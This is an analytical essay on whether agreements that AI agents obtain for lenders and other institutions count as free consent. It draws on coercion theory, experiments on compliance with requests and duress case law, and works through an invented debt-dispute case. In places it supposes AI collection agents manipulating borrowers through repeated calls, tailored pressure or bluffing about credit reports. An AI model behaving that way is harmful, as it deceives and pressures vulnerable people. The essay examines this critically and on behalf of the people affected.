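# Consent obtained by AI systems under unequal power

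## What consent requires and how unequal power affects it

Companies and public bodies now use AI agents to ask people for agreement. An AI agent here means an AI system that talks to people and acts for someone else, such as a lender, an employer, an online platform or a government office. It may ask a person to agree to a repayment plan, a settlement, new contract terms or the use of their personal data. The institution behind the agent can usually do far more to the person than the person can do to it. A "yes" therefore doesn't show whether the person agreed freely or agreed because the consequences of refusing would have been too serious.

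Debt collection is an early example. *Better than Human* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI and human callers who phoned consumer borrowers with overdue debts, using a randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity, which compares people just either side of a cutoff. The AI callers were substantially worse at getting borrowers to repay, and handing the calls to humans six days into the delinquency closed much of the gap. Those callers belong to an earlier generation of AI, so the result does not measure how well current systems perform. The study does show that by 2024 lenders were already using AI to phone people in arrears.

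### What consent does and what it needs

Consent is agreement that changes what the other party may rightfully do. Taking $100 from a neighbour's wallet is theft, but if the neighbour agreed to it, the $100 is a gift. A demand for $100 a month becomes a contract that a court can enforce once the other side accepts it. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, distinguishes promising, which creates obligations for oneself, from consenting, which creates rights for others. Someone who settles a disputed debt does both. She promises to pay, and she gives up her objection, so the creditor is free to collect money it may have had no right to.

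Because saying yes can change what others are allowed to do, philosophers and courts count it as consent only under certain conditions. These conditions are most developed in medical ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual three: the person has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information, and agrees voluntarily.

*Decision-Making Capacity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, so it can vary from one decision to another. Someone on heavy medication may be able to choose a payment date but unable to understand what dropping a legal claim would mean.

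The information requirement is harder to define. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, valid consent requires the person to understand what she is authorising, besides having capacity and acting voluntarily. A doctor who gives a prognosis in obscure Latin has disclosed it without informing the patient. Some philosophers nonetheless think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so a patient who ignores a clear explanation can still give valid consent. An AI agent that presents the terms of a settlement too fast for the person to follow does not meet the requirement on either view.

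The remaining condition is freedom to refuse, which unequal power weakens most. A gun to the head clearly removes that freedom. Cases are harder to judge when a person could say no, but the other side controls what they would lose by doing so.

Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that American law faces a general crisis of consent. They point out that courts mostly treat consent as either present or absent, while its moral quality comes in degrees. On their account, an agreement carries less weight the more the other side used force or threats, the more unequal the power was, and the harder it was to change the proposal or choose something else. An agreement can therefore be legally valid even when the quality of consent is poor. Judges enforce the legal minimum through defences such as fraud, incapacity, duress, undue influence and unconscionability, any of which may release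 a person from a contract.

### Where unequal power comes from

A power asymmetry is a relationship in which one side can impose or withhold much more than the other can. The most familiar source is control of something the other side needs, such as wages, housing, medicine or credit. Another source is better information. For example, a customer who disputes a bill usually has to argue from the company's own records. Authority can also create an asymmetry, even without control of goods or information. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses a patient who takes a drug he is not convinced he needs, because the doctor has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. Some parties can also punish a refusal directly, by dismissing, suing, fining or reporting the person.

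Power of this kind can affect a person's answer even when no one uses it. Suppose a doctor asks her own patient to join a study she runs, and he fears that his care will suffer if he declines, though she has neither said nor intended this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many medical ethicists would still doubt that his consent is voluntary, because a patient in his position has reason to worry.

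Leverage is the part of an institution's influence that comes from what happens to a person who refuses. It does not depend on eloquence, so a notice that the electricity will go off on Friday has the same leverage whether a skilled negotiator reads it aloud or it arrives on a printed card.

Inequality by itself cannot void consent, since most valid contracts are between unequals. Banks are more powerful than nearly everyone who borrows from them, and phone companies are more powerful than their customers. If that disparity alone voided agreements, ordinary people could make no binding agreements with these firms. The poorest would probably lose first, because few lenders would accept a promise that no court would enforce. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer thought it a mistake to treat difficult circumstances and inequality as invalidating consent, though Levinson and Pozen read him as conceding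 that these conditions can affect how we judge it.

A lack of good alternatives also does not by itself make consent invalid. A rich patient who will die without a very unpleasant drug has no decent alternative, yet no one thinks her doctor acts wrongly in accepting her consent. Some philosophers conclude that consent fails only when the proposal itself unfairly reduces a person's options, as a robber's does and the doctor's does not. This seems broadly right but incomplete. Suppose researchers want poor patients to join a risky trial and give them a life-saving drug whether or not they enrol. The patients decide more freely than they would if they had to enrol to get the drug, even though that condition would take away nothing they already had.

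In the first half of the twentieth century, the American legal realists Robert Hale and Morris Cohen argued for a more radical view. They held that workers accept employment contracts under coercion, because the law creates the unequal bargaining positions and then enforces the resulting contracts. This is a strong criticism of the background rules, but it is too blunt a test for a single agreement, as two cases from Kiener's *Coercion* show. One employer tells a worker to do her job or lose it, and another tells her to sleep with him or lose it. Both employers have the same power over her, and she stands to lose the same thing, but a usable test has to distinguish the two cases. Even Anderson, a philosopher whose account of coercion rests on differences in power, requires that one person use the difference to constrain what the other can do.

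### Five ways of getting a yes

If unequal power alone does not decide whether consent is valid, then how the stronger side gets that consent must decide it. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's own judgement. For example, a caller persuades a borrower by showing her that a repayment plan would cost her less than another month of late fees.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how to define it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups their proposals by whether they emphasize bypassed reason, trickery or pressure. Guilt trips are a problem for any theory that defines manipulation as hidden influence, because the target often knows what is happening. A caller who keeps a borrower on the phone dwelling on how she has let her children down is manipulating her, even if she recognizes the tactic and the caller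 says nothing false.

Deception creates a false belief, as when the caller invents a midnight deadline. Separating it from manipulation is useful because an invented deadline is much easier to prove than a guilt trip, and contract law has defences specifically for fraud and misrepresentation. Some writers nonetheless class deception as a kind of manipulation.

Coercion means getting agreement by making refusal unacceptable, usually through a threat, as when a robber says "Your money or your life." According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with the options a person has, while manipulation leaves those options alone and distorts how she chooses among them.

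Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it can leave that person better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) recounts John Locke's example of a merchant who charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. The captain understands the deal and gains by it, since he may save his ship, and the merchant did not cause the danger. Locke objects to the price, which exceeds the market rate only because this buyer is desperate. Because the captain is competent and informed, checking only for those conditions may miss what is wrong with the bargain.

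### What changes when an AI agent asks

An institution that replaces a human caller with an AI agent still has the same power over the person called. A lender, for example, holds the loan, keeps the account records and decides whether to report a missed payment. The agent has no claim on the borrower and nothing of its own to withhold, so any leverage in the conversation belongs to the lender, which is the real party to the agreement.

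Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reach a similar position by considering AI systems that restrict their own users, such as an assistant that will not order meat. They argue that if anyone coerces the user, it is primarily the person or organisation that set the assistant's rules, and the AI is only the means. They add that there is no coercion while the user can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat herself. A borrower in arrears rarely has such alternatives, because she cannot move an existing debt to a lender with a gentler agent unless someone will refinance it.

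Several firms may have helped build the agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts who worried that responsibility becomes hard to trace when the model, the tools and the data come from different suppliers. That matters a great deal for dividing liability, but it doesn't change who receives the borrower's money. The institution's purpose can also affect whether the agent's words are manipulative. In one of the workshop's examples, an agent that nudges a person to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk may well serve her interests, but the same nudge may be exploitative manipulation if it is issued mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance requirement.

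AI agents change how consent is requested. One agent can hold the same conversation with millions of people, so a misleading sentence that only one debt collector might once have used reaches all of a lender's borrowers. The agent can also adapt to each person. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent too closely tuned to one person can amplify her biases and become a means of manipulating her.

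An AI collector can also keep asking, because another call costs the lender almost nothing, whereas a human collector has limited hours and other accounts to work. The borrower's patience is still limited, and if she agrees on the ninth call to make the calls stop, her agreement is weak evidence that she wanted the plan. The workshop's participants thought that slight, persistent influence might be more dangerous than an overt attack, because it builds up without people noticing. They also criticised privacy rules for treating consent as a single event. They were concerned with agents that carry out long tasks for a user, but the criticism also applies to repeated requests, since a review of only the ninth call would miss the borrower's eight earlier refusals.

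Finally, the agent may not be allowed to relent. The product page for Gradient Labs' *Borrower Lifecycle Agent* advertises negotiation within workout rules approved by the lender. A company announcement in FF News describes voice agents from Chaseit.ai that negotiate repayment plans within the lender's guidelines and pass complex cases to human staff. These vendors' descriptions do not establish how often a borrower in difficulty reaches a person. A human collector who hears a good argument can sometimes waive a fee or ask a supervisor, but an agent without permission to waive the fee cannot do so, however good the argument is. The borrower may therefore think she is negotiating when the terms are already fixed. The same limits can also protect her by stopping the agent from improvising harsher terms.

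### An invented case

In an invented case, a borrower is two payments behind on a $1,200 debt and disputes $300 of it as fees the lender wrongly charged. The lender's AI agent calls her and offers a twelve-month repayment plan if she drops the dispute. Otherwise, it says, the lender will report the debt to a credit bureau, a company that keeps payment records for other lenders to consult. If she agrees and repays the debt in equal instalments without interest, she will pay $100 a month, including $25 towards fees she says she does not owe.

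The lender controls the plan the borrower needs and the account records relevant to the disputed fees, and it can damage her credit record. She has little power by comparison, since she can only withhold payment and complain. Nothing in the facts suggests she lacks capacity. Whether she has enough information depends on what the agent has told her about the fees and what she gives up by dropping the dispute. Her freedom to refuse is the most doubtful of the three conditions, particularly because the lender could have offered the plan while leaving the dispute open.

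The warning about the credit bureau is leverage, and it would carry the same consequence in a form letter. The agent's persuasive skill is the influence it has through what it says and how it says it, including its wording, its timing and its response when she objects, while the consequences of refusing stay the same. Both may have influenced her decision, but her agreement alone doesn't show how much each did.

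Anyone judging her agreement should first ask what she would have lost by refusing and whether the agent made a threat or an offer. The answer depends on the baseline, the situation with which one compares the proposal, and philosophers dispute how to choose it. The next question is whether there was duress, which concerns agreements made under improper threats. Without such a threat, the agreement may still fail for undue influence, the abuse of a relationship of trust or dominance, or for unconscionability, which requires unfair bargaining and unfair terms. Consumer and data-protection law can impose further duties on the lender even where the contract would otherwise stand. The person judging the agreement should then check the conversation and any accompanying screens for dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they did not intend or would not otherwise make. They should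 also consider the evidence on how persuasive AI systems are, and an evaluation that can separate the agent's skill from the lender's leverage. Finally, they should ask what would have let her refuse the settlement, or keep the dispute open, without harming her credit record.

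## Working out what refusal costs and whether the proposal is a threat

### Listing the consequences of refusal

Judging whether someone agreed freely starts with what would have happened if she had said no. An assessor can list each consequence of refusing, who would have caused it, and whether the institution could have waived it. If the institution could easily waive a consequence, it has chosen to attach that consequence to refusal. A patient who refuses an operation may also face terrible consequences, but they come from the disease, and the surgeon cannot waive them.

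For the borrower in the invented case, the costs of refusing the settlement look like this:

| If she refuses | Who causes it | Could the lender waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her missed payments stay overdue | She does, and the lender too if its fees put her behind | Yes, by giving her more time |
| She gets no twelve-month plan | The lender | Yes, by offering the plan with the dispute left open |
| The credit bureau receives a report | The lender | Yes, at least until someone decides the dispute |
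| Other lenders charge her more or turn her down | Those lenders, in response to the report | Only by holding back the report |

The last column covers the lender, which can change any rule that stops its agent from relenting. The list should also record what the agent led her to expect, since people sometimes give in to a warning that nobody meant to carry out.

Refusing also has a benefit, because she keeps her dispute. If she has an even chance of winning $300, the dispute is worth $150 to her on average, ignoring the time and worry it takes. The settlement makes her better off only if the plan and the avoided report are together worth more than $150 to her. If the plan alone is worth $100, she would have had reason to turn it down had there been no warning, so the warning probably explains her agreement. If the plan alone is worth $200, she had reason to accept it anyway.

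How much refusal must cost before a proposal can count as coercive is hard to pin down. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, compares how well off a person would be if she complied and escaped the penalty with how well off she would be if she refused and suffered it. A proposal is coercive only if the difference reaches some threshold *n*:

*u*(comply, no penalty) − *u*(refuse, penalty) ≥ *n*

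A robber's victim stands to lose far more by refusing than any plausible threshold for coercion requires, while someone who hands over money to stop a stranger tying his shoelaces together stands to lose too little. Zimmerman imagines a case in between, in which a man must pay $199 or have ink thrown on his $200 blazer, and reports no clear intuition about it. Even a large loss is not enough for coercion, because it also matters whether someone has made a threat.

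### Threats, offers and baselines

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms that philosophers still use. He held that people coerce by making threats, and that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline if she refuses. Kiener explains that Nozick had two baselines in mind, what one would normally expect to happen and what morality requires. The two usually coincide. A robber who demands someone's money or her life makes a threat on either baseline, because people normally keep both and have a right to.

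In Nozick's best-known case, whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the owner is threatening him.

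Under the same rule, the normal baseline can apply instead. A drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day also demands that the addict do a disagreeable task. Morality presumably requires the supplier to sell no drugs at all, but the addict would rather have the usual deal, so Nozick counts the new demand as a threat.

Preference seems a poor guide to choosing the baseline. If a lender has for years let late payments pass without being obliged to, its borrowers will naturally prefer that leniency as their baseline. The lender would then be threatening them merely by starting to enforce the contract. Zimmerman endorses a similar objection that Harry Frankfurt made about prices. On the normal baseline, a seller who raises a price threatens the customer, but if the customer can buy elsewhere, the new price is only unattractive.

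Frankfurt instead asks how the person would have fared without the proposer's intervention, and then whether she depends on the proposer for something she needs. On this view, a butcher who raises his prices makes no threat unless he takes improper advantage of his power over a customer. This explains the price rise well, but it makes wrongdoing necessary for coercion. Zimmerman replies with an example from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor threatens to stop funding a college unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and asks for something just, but the threat still seems coercive.

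Under Alan Wertheimer's test, as Gauthier sets it out in *Just Bargains*, a proposal is coercive only if it leaves the person no reasonable choice except to accept, and leaves her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the proposer. Wertheimer's own wording specifies that, to meet the second condition, the proposer must be proposing to violate her rights, or to fail in an obligation to her, if she refuses. A plea bargain is not coercive under this test, even though the defendant was better off before the charges, because he has no right to be left alone by the prosecutor. The prosecutor may therefore offer him a lesser charge in return for a guilty plea.

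In Wertheimer's example, a lifeguard sees a swimmer in distress and demands a large payment before he will rescue her. Whether his proposal is a threat depends on the baseline we choose. If the baseline is what would happen without the lifeguard, the swimmer drowns, so the proposal looks like an offer until we add Frankfurt's question about improper advantage. If the baseline is what normally happens, the proposal is a threat, because lifeguards ordinarily rescue people without demanding payment. But if this lifeguard has always charged, his demand is what we would normally expect of him, so he can turn a threat into an offer by routinely extorting swimmers. On Wertheimer's test, the proposal is still a threat, because the swimmer has no reasonable alternative and the lifeguard has a duty to save her, so she would be worse off than she has a right to be if he left her.

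This answer requires us to know what the lifeguard owes her before we can call the demand coercive. Zimmerman thinks this is backwards. People object to coercion because it takes away freedom, and if every claim of coercion depends on an earlier claim about rights, the charge of coercion adds nothing to the argument. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use coercion to show that an economic system is unjust, but it matters less when deciding whether a particular agreement should bind someone. Kiener notes that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they need a further value judgement to say when it invalidates consent. Wertheimer's test is the most useful of these for judging particular agreements, provided that whoever applies it states which right is at stake.

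### Offers to people with no good alternative

Zimmerman was mainly interested in wage offers. A worker who must choose between a miserable job and hunger is usually glad of the job, so the employer has made an offer, not a threat. Zimmerman argues that an offer can still coerce if there is a feasible alternative to the worker's present situation that she would strongly prefer, and the people making the offer are preventing her from having it.

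Two factory owners on an island illustrate the difference between coercion and exploitation. Owner A kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job when his only alternative is to starve. Owner B, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches the man before A returns and offers him a job just as bad. The man has the same options whichever owner he meets. According to Zimmerman, both owners exploit him, but only A coerces him, because only A put him in a position where he would have to accept.

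The same distinction applies to monopolies. In Zimmerman's view, someone who secretly buys up all the penicillin and sells it to an infected patient at an outrageous price coerces the patient, but charging the same price because an accident destroyed all the other stocks is only exploitation.

According to Anderson's encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers*, Larry Alexander objected that the condition about prevention covers too much. He argued that employers could give their capital to their workers, who would surely prefer that, so employers who keep it "prevent" the preferred alternative, and practically every wage offer becomes coercive. Zimmerman had tried to distinguish actively blocking an alternative from merely failing to supply it. But he left open a hard case in Ohio, where workers tried to buy a closing steelworks and nobody would lend them the money. The condition works best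 where the proposer did something identifiable to prevent the alternative, as the kidnapper did.

An exploitative offer can affect whether an agreement is binding even if it isn't coercive, so it still matters whether the terms are fair when there is no coercion. Zimmerman compares two people who each demand a man's life savings to rescue him from the water. One pushed him in, and the other was passing by. The passer-by coerces no one, but Zimmerman thinks the promise to pay him is probably just as void morally, because the terms are so grossly unfair.

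Philosophers disagree about whether hardship that the institution did not cause can undermine consent. Wertheimer holds that it cannot do so by itself. His view is easy to accept for a patient with gangrene who must agree to an amputation or probably die, but he also applies it to a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving surgery only if the child's mother becomes his mistress. The millionaire did not make her poor and has no duty to pay, so on Wertheimer's account her consent is valid, however badly the millionaire behaves. Joel Feinberg disagreed. Kiener reports that Feinberg thought an offer is coercive when a person must either comply or suffer something unacceptable, whether or not the proposer controls her situation.

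Gauthier accepts Wertheimer's definition but objects to how he applies it. No law could give the patient a healthy leg, whereas the mother faces her choice only because the state will not pay for the surgery. Gauthier also points out that Wertheimer would let the law forbid employers from offering jobs in exchange for sex, because they would still need workers and would have to hire them on better terms. Gauthier argues that if the effect on future offers can justify a prohibition there, we have to consider that effect in other cases too. Allowing a kind of bargain may create a market in it and worsen the inequality that drives people to accept.

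Gauthier's question matters in practice for repayment plans. If the law barred lenders from offering plans only to borrowers who drop their disputes, lenders would still want their money, so they would have a reason to keep offering plans. This makes them more like the employer than the millionaire, who might keep his fortune. Some lenders might offer fewer plans or charge more for them, and only evidence from actual lenders could show how many would.

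Hardship alone should not invalidate an agreement, but it leaves the person without a reasonable alternative, which meets the first half of Wertheimer's test. Whether the agreement is valid then depends on what the institution demanded and whether it was entitled to demand it.

### The power behind the proposal

The theories so far mainly concern the options of the person who receives the proposal. Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, argues that they neglect the person who makes it. Nozick did require the coercer to issue a threat, intend it to work and believe that it would, but a child with a toy water pistol can meet those conditions as well as a robber can. Unless we already know what a threat is, so can a bookseller who refuses to sell a book below a certain price. The robber differs from both in having the power to do serious harm and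 a credible readiness to use it.

Anderson would therefore ask what kind of power the coercer has, how much damage he can do, how likely he is to carry out his threats, and what might deter him. The coercer need not have this power himself. For example, a robber with an imitation handgun succeeds because other people have used real ones.

An AI agent that collects debts likewise relies on the lender's power, and most of the evidence about that power is outside the conversation. This evidence includes the lender's arrangements with the credit bureau, how many borrowers the lender reported after they refused a plan, and how soon it reported them. If the lender's software files a report whenever a call ends without agreement, the agent's gentle wording does little to reduce the pressure. If the lender has never reported anyone, the agent is bluffing, and the borrower may have agreed because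 of a false statement.

Anderson defines coercion without moral terms, so a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him, even though the order is justified. Evidence of power can show that an institution coerced someone, but not that it acted wrongly or that the agreement should be treated as invalid.

In *Are markets coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026), Zwolinski tries to keep a definition of this kind while explaining why some coercion matters more than the rest. Many defenders of free markets say voluntary exchange is never coercive, because coercion requires violating rights. The legal realist Hale thought all markets were coercive, because the state enforces every owner's right to exclude others. Zwolinski rejects both views. Against Hale, Zwolinski points out that the state also enforces people's rights over their own bodies, so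 by Hale's reasoning someone who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the dying patient who needs it.

Zwolinski instead treats whether coercion occurs as a factual question. One party coerces another when it restricts the other's options through power that institutions back. How much this matters morally is a separate question, which depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one party controls the other. The coercion is serious on all three counts when the only employer in a company town offers subsistence wages. An employer in a competitive labour market with unemployment insurance still restricts people's options, but much less seriously.

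Another of Zwolinski's cases resembles a settlement with a lender. An employer requires new workers to give up access to a court and accept private arbitration. How serious this is depends partly on how many other employers require the same clause, because a worker can avoid it only by finding one that doesn't. Similarly, if most lenders in a market buy AI agents that will not offer a plan while a dispute is open, a borrower loses the chance to choose a more flexible lender before she borrows, even though no single lender is to blame.

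Zwolinski's approach gives no cutoff, which is a weakness, at least for someone who has to decide about one agreement. It can show that one settlement involved more troubling pressure than another, but a court must either enforce a settlement or refuse to. The approach is more useful for deciding which of a lender's practices deserve attention first.

### Why observers misjudge how free people feel

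Several of these tests require an outsider to decide whether a person had a reasonable alternative, or could have been expected to refuse. Experiments on requests to search people's belongings suggest that outsiders are bad at part of this task. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, randomly divided 203 students at a university in the northeastern United States into two groups. An experimenter asked each student in one group to unlock their phone and hand it over to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". Students in the other group sat in the same laboratory and only imagined the request.

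Of the 103 students who received the request, 100 (97.1 per cent) handed over their phones. Among those who imagined it, 27.6 per cent said they would comply, and only 14.1 per cent thought a reasonable person would. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who received the request rated how free they felt to refuse at 3.3 on average, while those who imagined it thought a reasonable person would feel freer, at 4.1.

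A second experiment, with 200 students in the analysis, tested whether it would help to tell people that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Of those who faced the request, 83.0 per cent complied after this notice and 90.4 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of all the people who received the notice, 81 per cent understood that they could refuse without penalty, against 30 per cent of the others. But the notice did not make those who faced the request feel significantly freer to refuse.

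The finding does not seem limited to students or telephones. Sommers and Bohns used Los Angeles police records from six months of 2006, when officers asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search and all but three agreed. They asked 99 people online to guess what share had agreed, offering a $1 bonus for a very close answer. The average guess was about 65 per cent. For later experiments in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked some people to let an experimenter read their web search history and asked others to imagine the request. About 27 per cent of those who imagined it said they would agree, but 92 per cent of those who received it did. The gap also appeared with requests to search people's bags, and it persisted in a more representative sample, even when participants were paid for accurate predictions.

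High compliance does not by itself prove pressure, since a lender whose borrowers nearly all accept its repayment plans may just have good plans. Sommers and Bohns infer pressure partly from what people said afterwards. In the second experiment, 17 students who had given up their phones thought a reasonable person would have refused, while only 5 who had refused thought a reasonable person would have complied. Sommers and Bohns acknowledge that the people who complied may have acted on their real preferences and that the forecasters may have been wrong about theirs. They think this unlikely, and the students' reports of feeling little freedom support their view.

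The experiments used human experimenters in the room, and earlier work by Bohns found that people comply less when a request comes by email or flyer. The size of the gap for an AI agent on the telephone is therefore unknown. But the gap in the experiments is large enough that a judge, auditor or complaints officer should give little weight to the thought "I would have said no". They should be just as careful with politeness, because American judges often treat a police officer's conversational tone as a sign that the person felt free to refuse, and an AI agent can keep up that tone through every call.

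The results also show a limit of listing the consequences of refusal. The students who received the notice would have lost nothing by refusing, yet most of them complied. Serious consequences are good evidence of pressure, but minor ones do not establish that someone felt able to refuse. Judging that also requires knowing how the agent made the request and how often people refuse it when it comes in another form, such as a letter they can answer in their own time.

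### Applying the baselines to the borrower

The agent's proposal to the borrower combines an offer with an apparent threat, which philosophers call a "throffer". Anderson's entry cites some theorists who think the coerciveness of such a proposal depends mainly on the strength of the threat, not on how attractive the offer is. It therefore helps to consider the report to the credit bureau first, without the plan.

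On the normal baseline, whether the agent is making a threat or an offer depends on what the lender usually does. If it usually reports borrowers once they are two payments behind, whether or not they dispute anything, refusal leaves her where she would have been anyway, and the agent is offering to spare her the report. If the lender usually waits until it has decided a dispute, the agent is threatening her with something worse than normal. The lender's records could show which practice it follows, but they would not settle whether the proposal is a threat, because a lender could turn its threats into offers by reporting every borrower who complained, just as the lifeguard does by always charging.

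Frankfurt's approach starts from what would have happened if the agent had never called. The lender might have reported the borrower that week, or done nothing for months. Either way, she depends on the lender, because no one else can give her a plan for this debt or hold back the lender's report. To judge whether the lender takes *improper* advantage of that dependence, we need to know what it owes her.

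So whether the proposal was a threat depends on whether she was entitled to have the dispute decided before any report. If she was, refusing should have left her with an open dispute, worth $150 on average, and no report until it was decided. The agent proposed to report her before then if she refused. That would have left her worse off than she was entitled to be, so the proposal was a threat. By Wertheimer's test, it was also coercive if she had no reasonable alternative to accepting. She might have had none if she was about to apply for a flat and the landlord would check her credit record. If her record was already poor and she had no plans to borrow, one more report might have done her little harm, and she could reasonably have refused.

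Suppose she had no such entitlement, and the lender could properly report the missed payments at once. Refusal would then leave her no worse off than she has a right to be. The agent is offering her time to pay and a cleaner credit record in exchange for a claim worth $150, which is not coercion by Wertheimer's test. It may still be exploitation if the lender gives up very little and can charge this much only because she is desperate.

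Her entitlement may also cover only the disputed part of the debt. The lender might be free to report that she missed payments on the $900 she admits owing, but not to report the disputed $300 as though she owed it. A warning that it will report the full $1,200 would then be partly a fair statement of what happens to late payers and partly a threat. Also, if she fell behind because the lender wrongly charged her $300, the lender helped create the hardship that makes her need the plan. The lender would then resemble a debtor in one of Zimmerman's examples, who will repay an old loan only if the creditor first does him a disagreeable favour.

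The lender's proposal might be illegitimate even if the lender was free to report her. Kiener describes a group of theorists who think a proposal can be illegitimate because of how it links a lawful act to a demand. For example, someone may report a crime to the police, but may not threaten to report it unless the offender joins a clinical trial. On this view, the lender's reason for the report matters. Zimmerman similarly distinguishes a prosecutor who brings a serious charge because the evidence supports it from one who brings it on weak evidence to frighten the defendant into a plea. The lender looks more like the second prosecutor if it normally reports borrowers after four missed payments and its agent raised the subject after two only because this borrower had a dispute to give up.

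Her entitlement could come from the loan contract, the lender's complaints procedure or the law, which has its own test for an improper threat. The lender's instructions to its agent are not evidence either way, because they show only what the lender decided to do if she refused, and the dispute is over whether it had the right to do that.

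## Testing an agreement for duress

Duress is the legal ground for undoing a contract that someone made because of an improper threat. Open Casebook's *Defenses* explains that such a contract is voidable, which means the threatened person can ask a court to cancel it or choose to keep it. To have it cancelled, she has to show that the other side made an improper threat, that she had no reasonable alternative to giving in, and that the threat led her to agree, so feeling pressured is not enough by itself.

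### The elements of duress

In the United States, the usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an American Law Institute summary of contract law that judges often follow but are not bound by. Under section 175, a person can undo a contract if the other party's improper threat induced her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. English courts have similar requirements for economic duress, but they ask whether the pressure was "illegitimate". Lord Burrows set out the English elements in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), a leading UK Supreme Court case on threats to do something lawful.

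A threat can be implicit. In the English case *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a bank discovered that a man had forged his father's signature on promissory notes. Its representatives told the father that they could not agree to stifle a prosecution and that a conviction would mean transportation for life. He took on the debt, and the House of Lords released him from it. An AI agent that only mentions what "could happen next" may be making a threat in the same way.

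Under Section 176 of the Restatement, improper threats include threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation), threats of criminal prosecution, threats to sue made in bad faith, and threats that breach the duty of good faith under an existing contract between the parties. A lender may therefore threaten to sue for money it believes a borrower owes, but may not threaten to have her prosecuted unless she pays. If the resulting bargain is unfair, a threat is also improper when carrying it out would hurt the recipient without much benefiting the person who made it, when earlier unfair dealing made it much more effective, or when it is some other use of power for illegitimate ends.

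English law has no set list of illegitimate threats. A threat to do something unlawful is generally illegitimate whatever the demand. If the threatened act is lawful, judges look mainly at the demand. In 1937, Lord Atkin gave the example of a blackmailer, who may have every right to reveal what he knows but must justify demanding money.

Whether someone had a reasonable alternative depends on what she could actually have done. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) gives the example of a supplier who threatens to hold back goods unless the buyer pays more than the contract price, and says there is no duress if the buyer can get identical goods elsewhere. A lawsuit can also be an alternative. In *Yingling Aircraft, Inc. v. Budde*, a man said he had signed a lease worth almost $60,000 because the other side threatened to keep his $7,196.88 down payment. The court said a common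 test is whether the person had an adequate legal remedy at the time. Someone who could have sued to recover a deposit may find it hard to explain why she signed instead. But the remedy also has to come in time, and one that takes six months is little help to a borrower whose landlord will check her credit next week.

The test for causation is whether the pressure led the actual person to agree. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, it does not matter that she was unusually timid. In English cases of economic duress, the pressure must have been a significant cause of the agreement. Focusing on the actual person avoids some of the error that Sommers and Bohns found when people imagined how freely someone else could refuse. A judge can still make that error when deciding whether the person's alternatives were reasonable.

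### A travel agency and its only airline

Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham, sold almost nothing but tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline with direct flights there from the UK. The airline could end their contract with about a month's notice. Several British agents claimed that the airline owed them commission, and some sued. Under pressure from the airline, Times Travel did not join them.

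In September 2012 the airline gave all its UK agents notice that it was ending their contracts, and offered them new ones. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. One of the agency's two directors had asked to take a draft of the new contract away to read it carefully, discuss it with his son and get legal advice, but the airline refused. The agency signed on 24 September, a week after the cut, and gave up all its claims for past commission under the new contract's terms.

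The agency later sued to undo the new contract. The trial judge found that the airline owed it the largest sum in dispute, which the agency put at more than £1.2 million, but had genuinely believed it did not owe the money. The airline had no real defence to a much smaller claim, for commission on fuel surcharges, but the judge did not find that it had acted in bad faith.

By the time the case reached the UK Supreme Court, nobody disputed that the pressure had caused the agency to sign, that the agency had no reasonable alternative, or that the airline was entitled to cut the agency's supply of tickets and end the contract. The only question was whether such lawful pressure was illegitimate. The trial judge had held that it was, the Court of Appeal had disagreed, and all five justices ruled for the airline.

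Lord Hodge, writing for four of the justices, accepted that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but found only two kinds of case in which English courts had granted a remedy. In one, someone exploits knowledge of a crime, as the bank did in *Williams v Bayley*. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, then demands that she give up the claim.

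A shipping case from 2012 illustrates the second kind. Shipowners broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China, then promised the customers a substitute ship and full compensation, so the customers stopped looking for another vessel. Once it was too late to find one, the owners refused to provide the substitute unless the customers gave up their claims. In Lord Hodge's view, the airline had used its monopoly harshly, but it had not weakened the agency by misleading it or doing anything similarly reprehensible.

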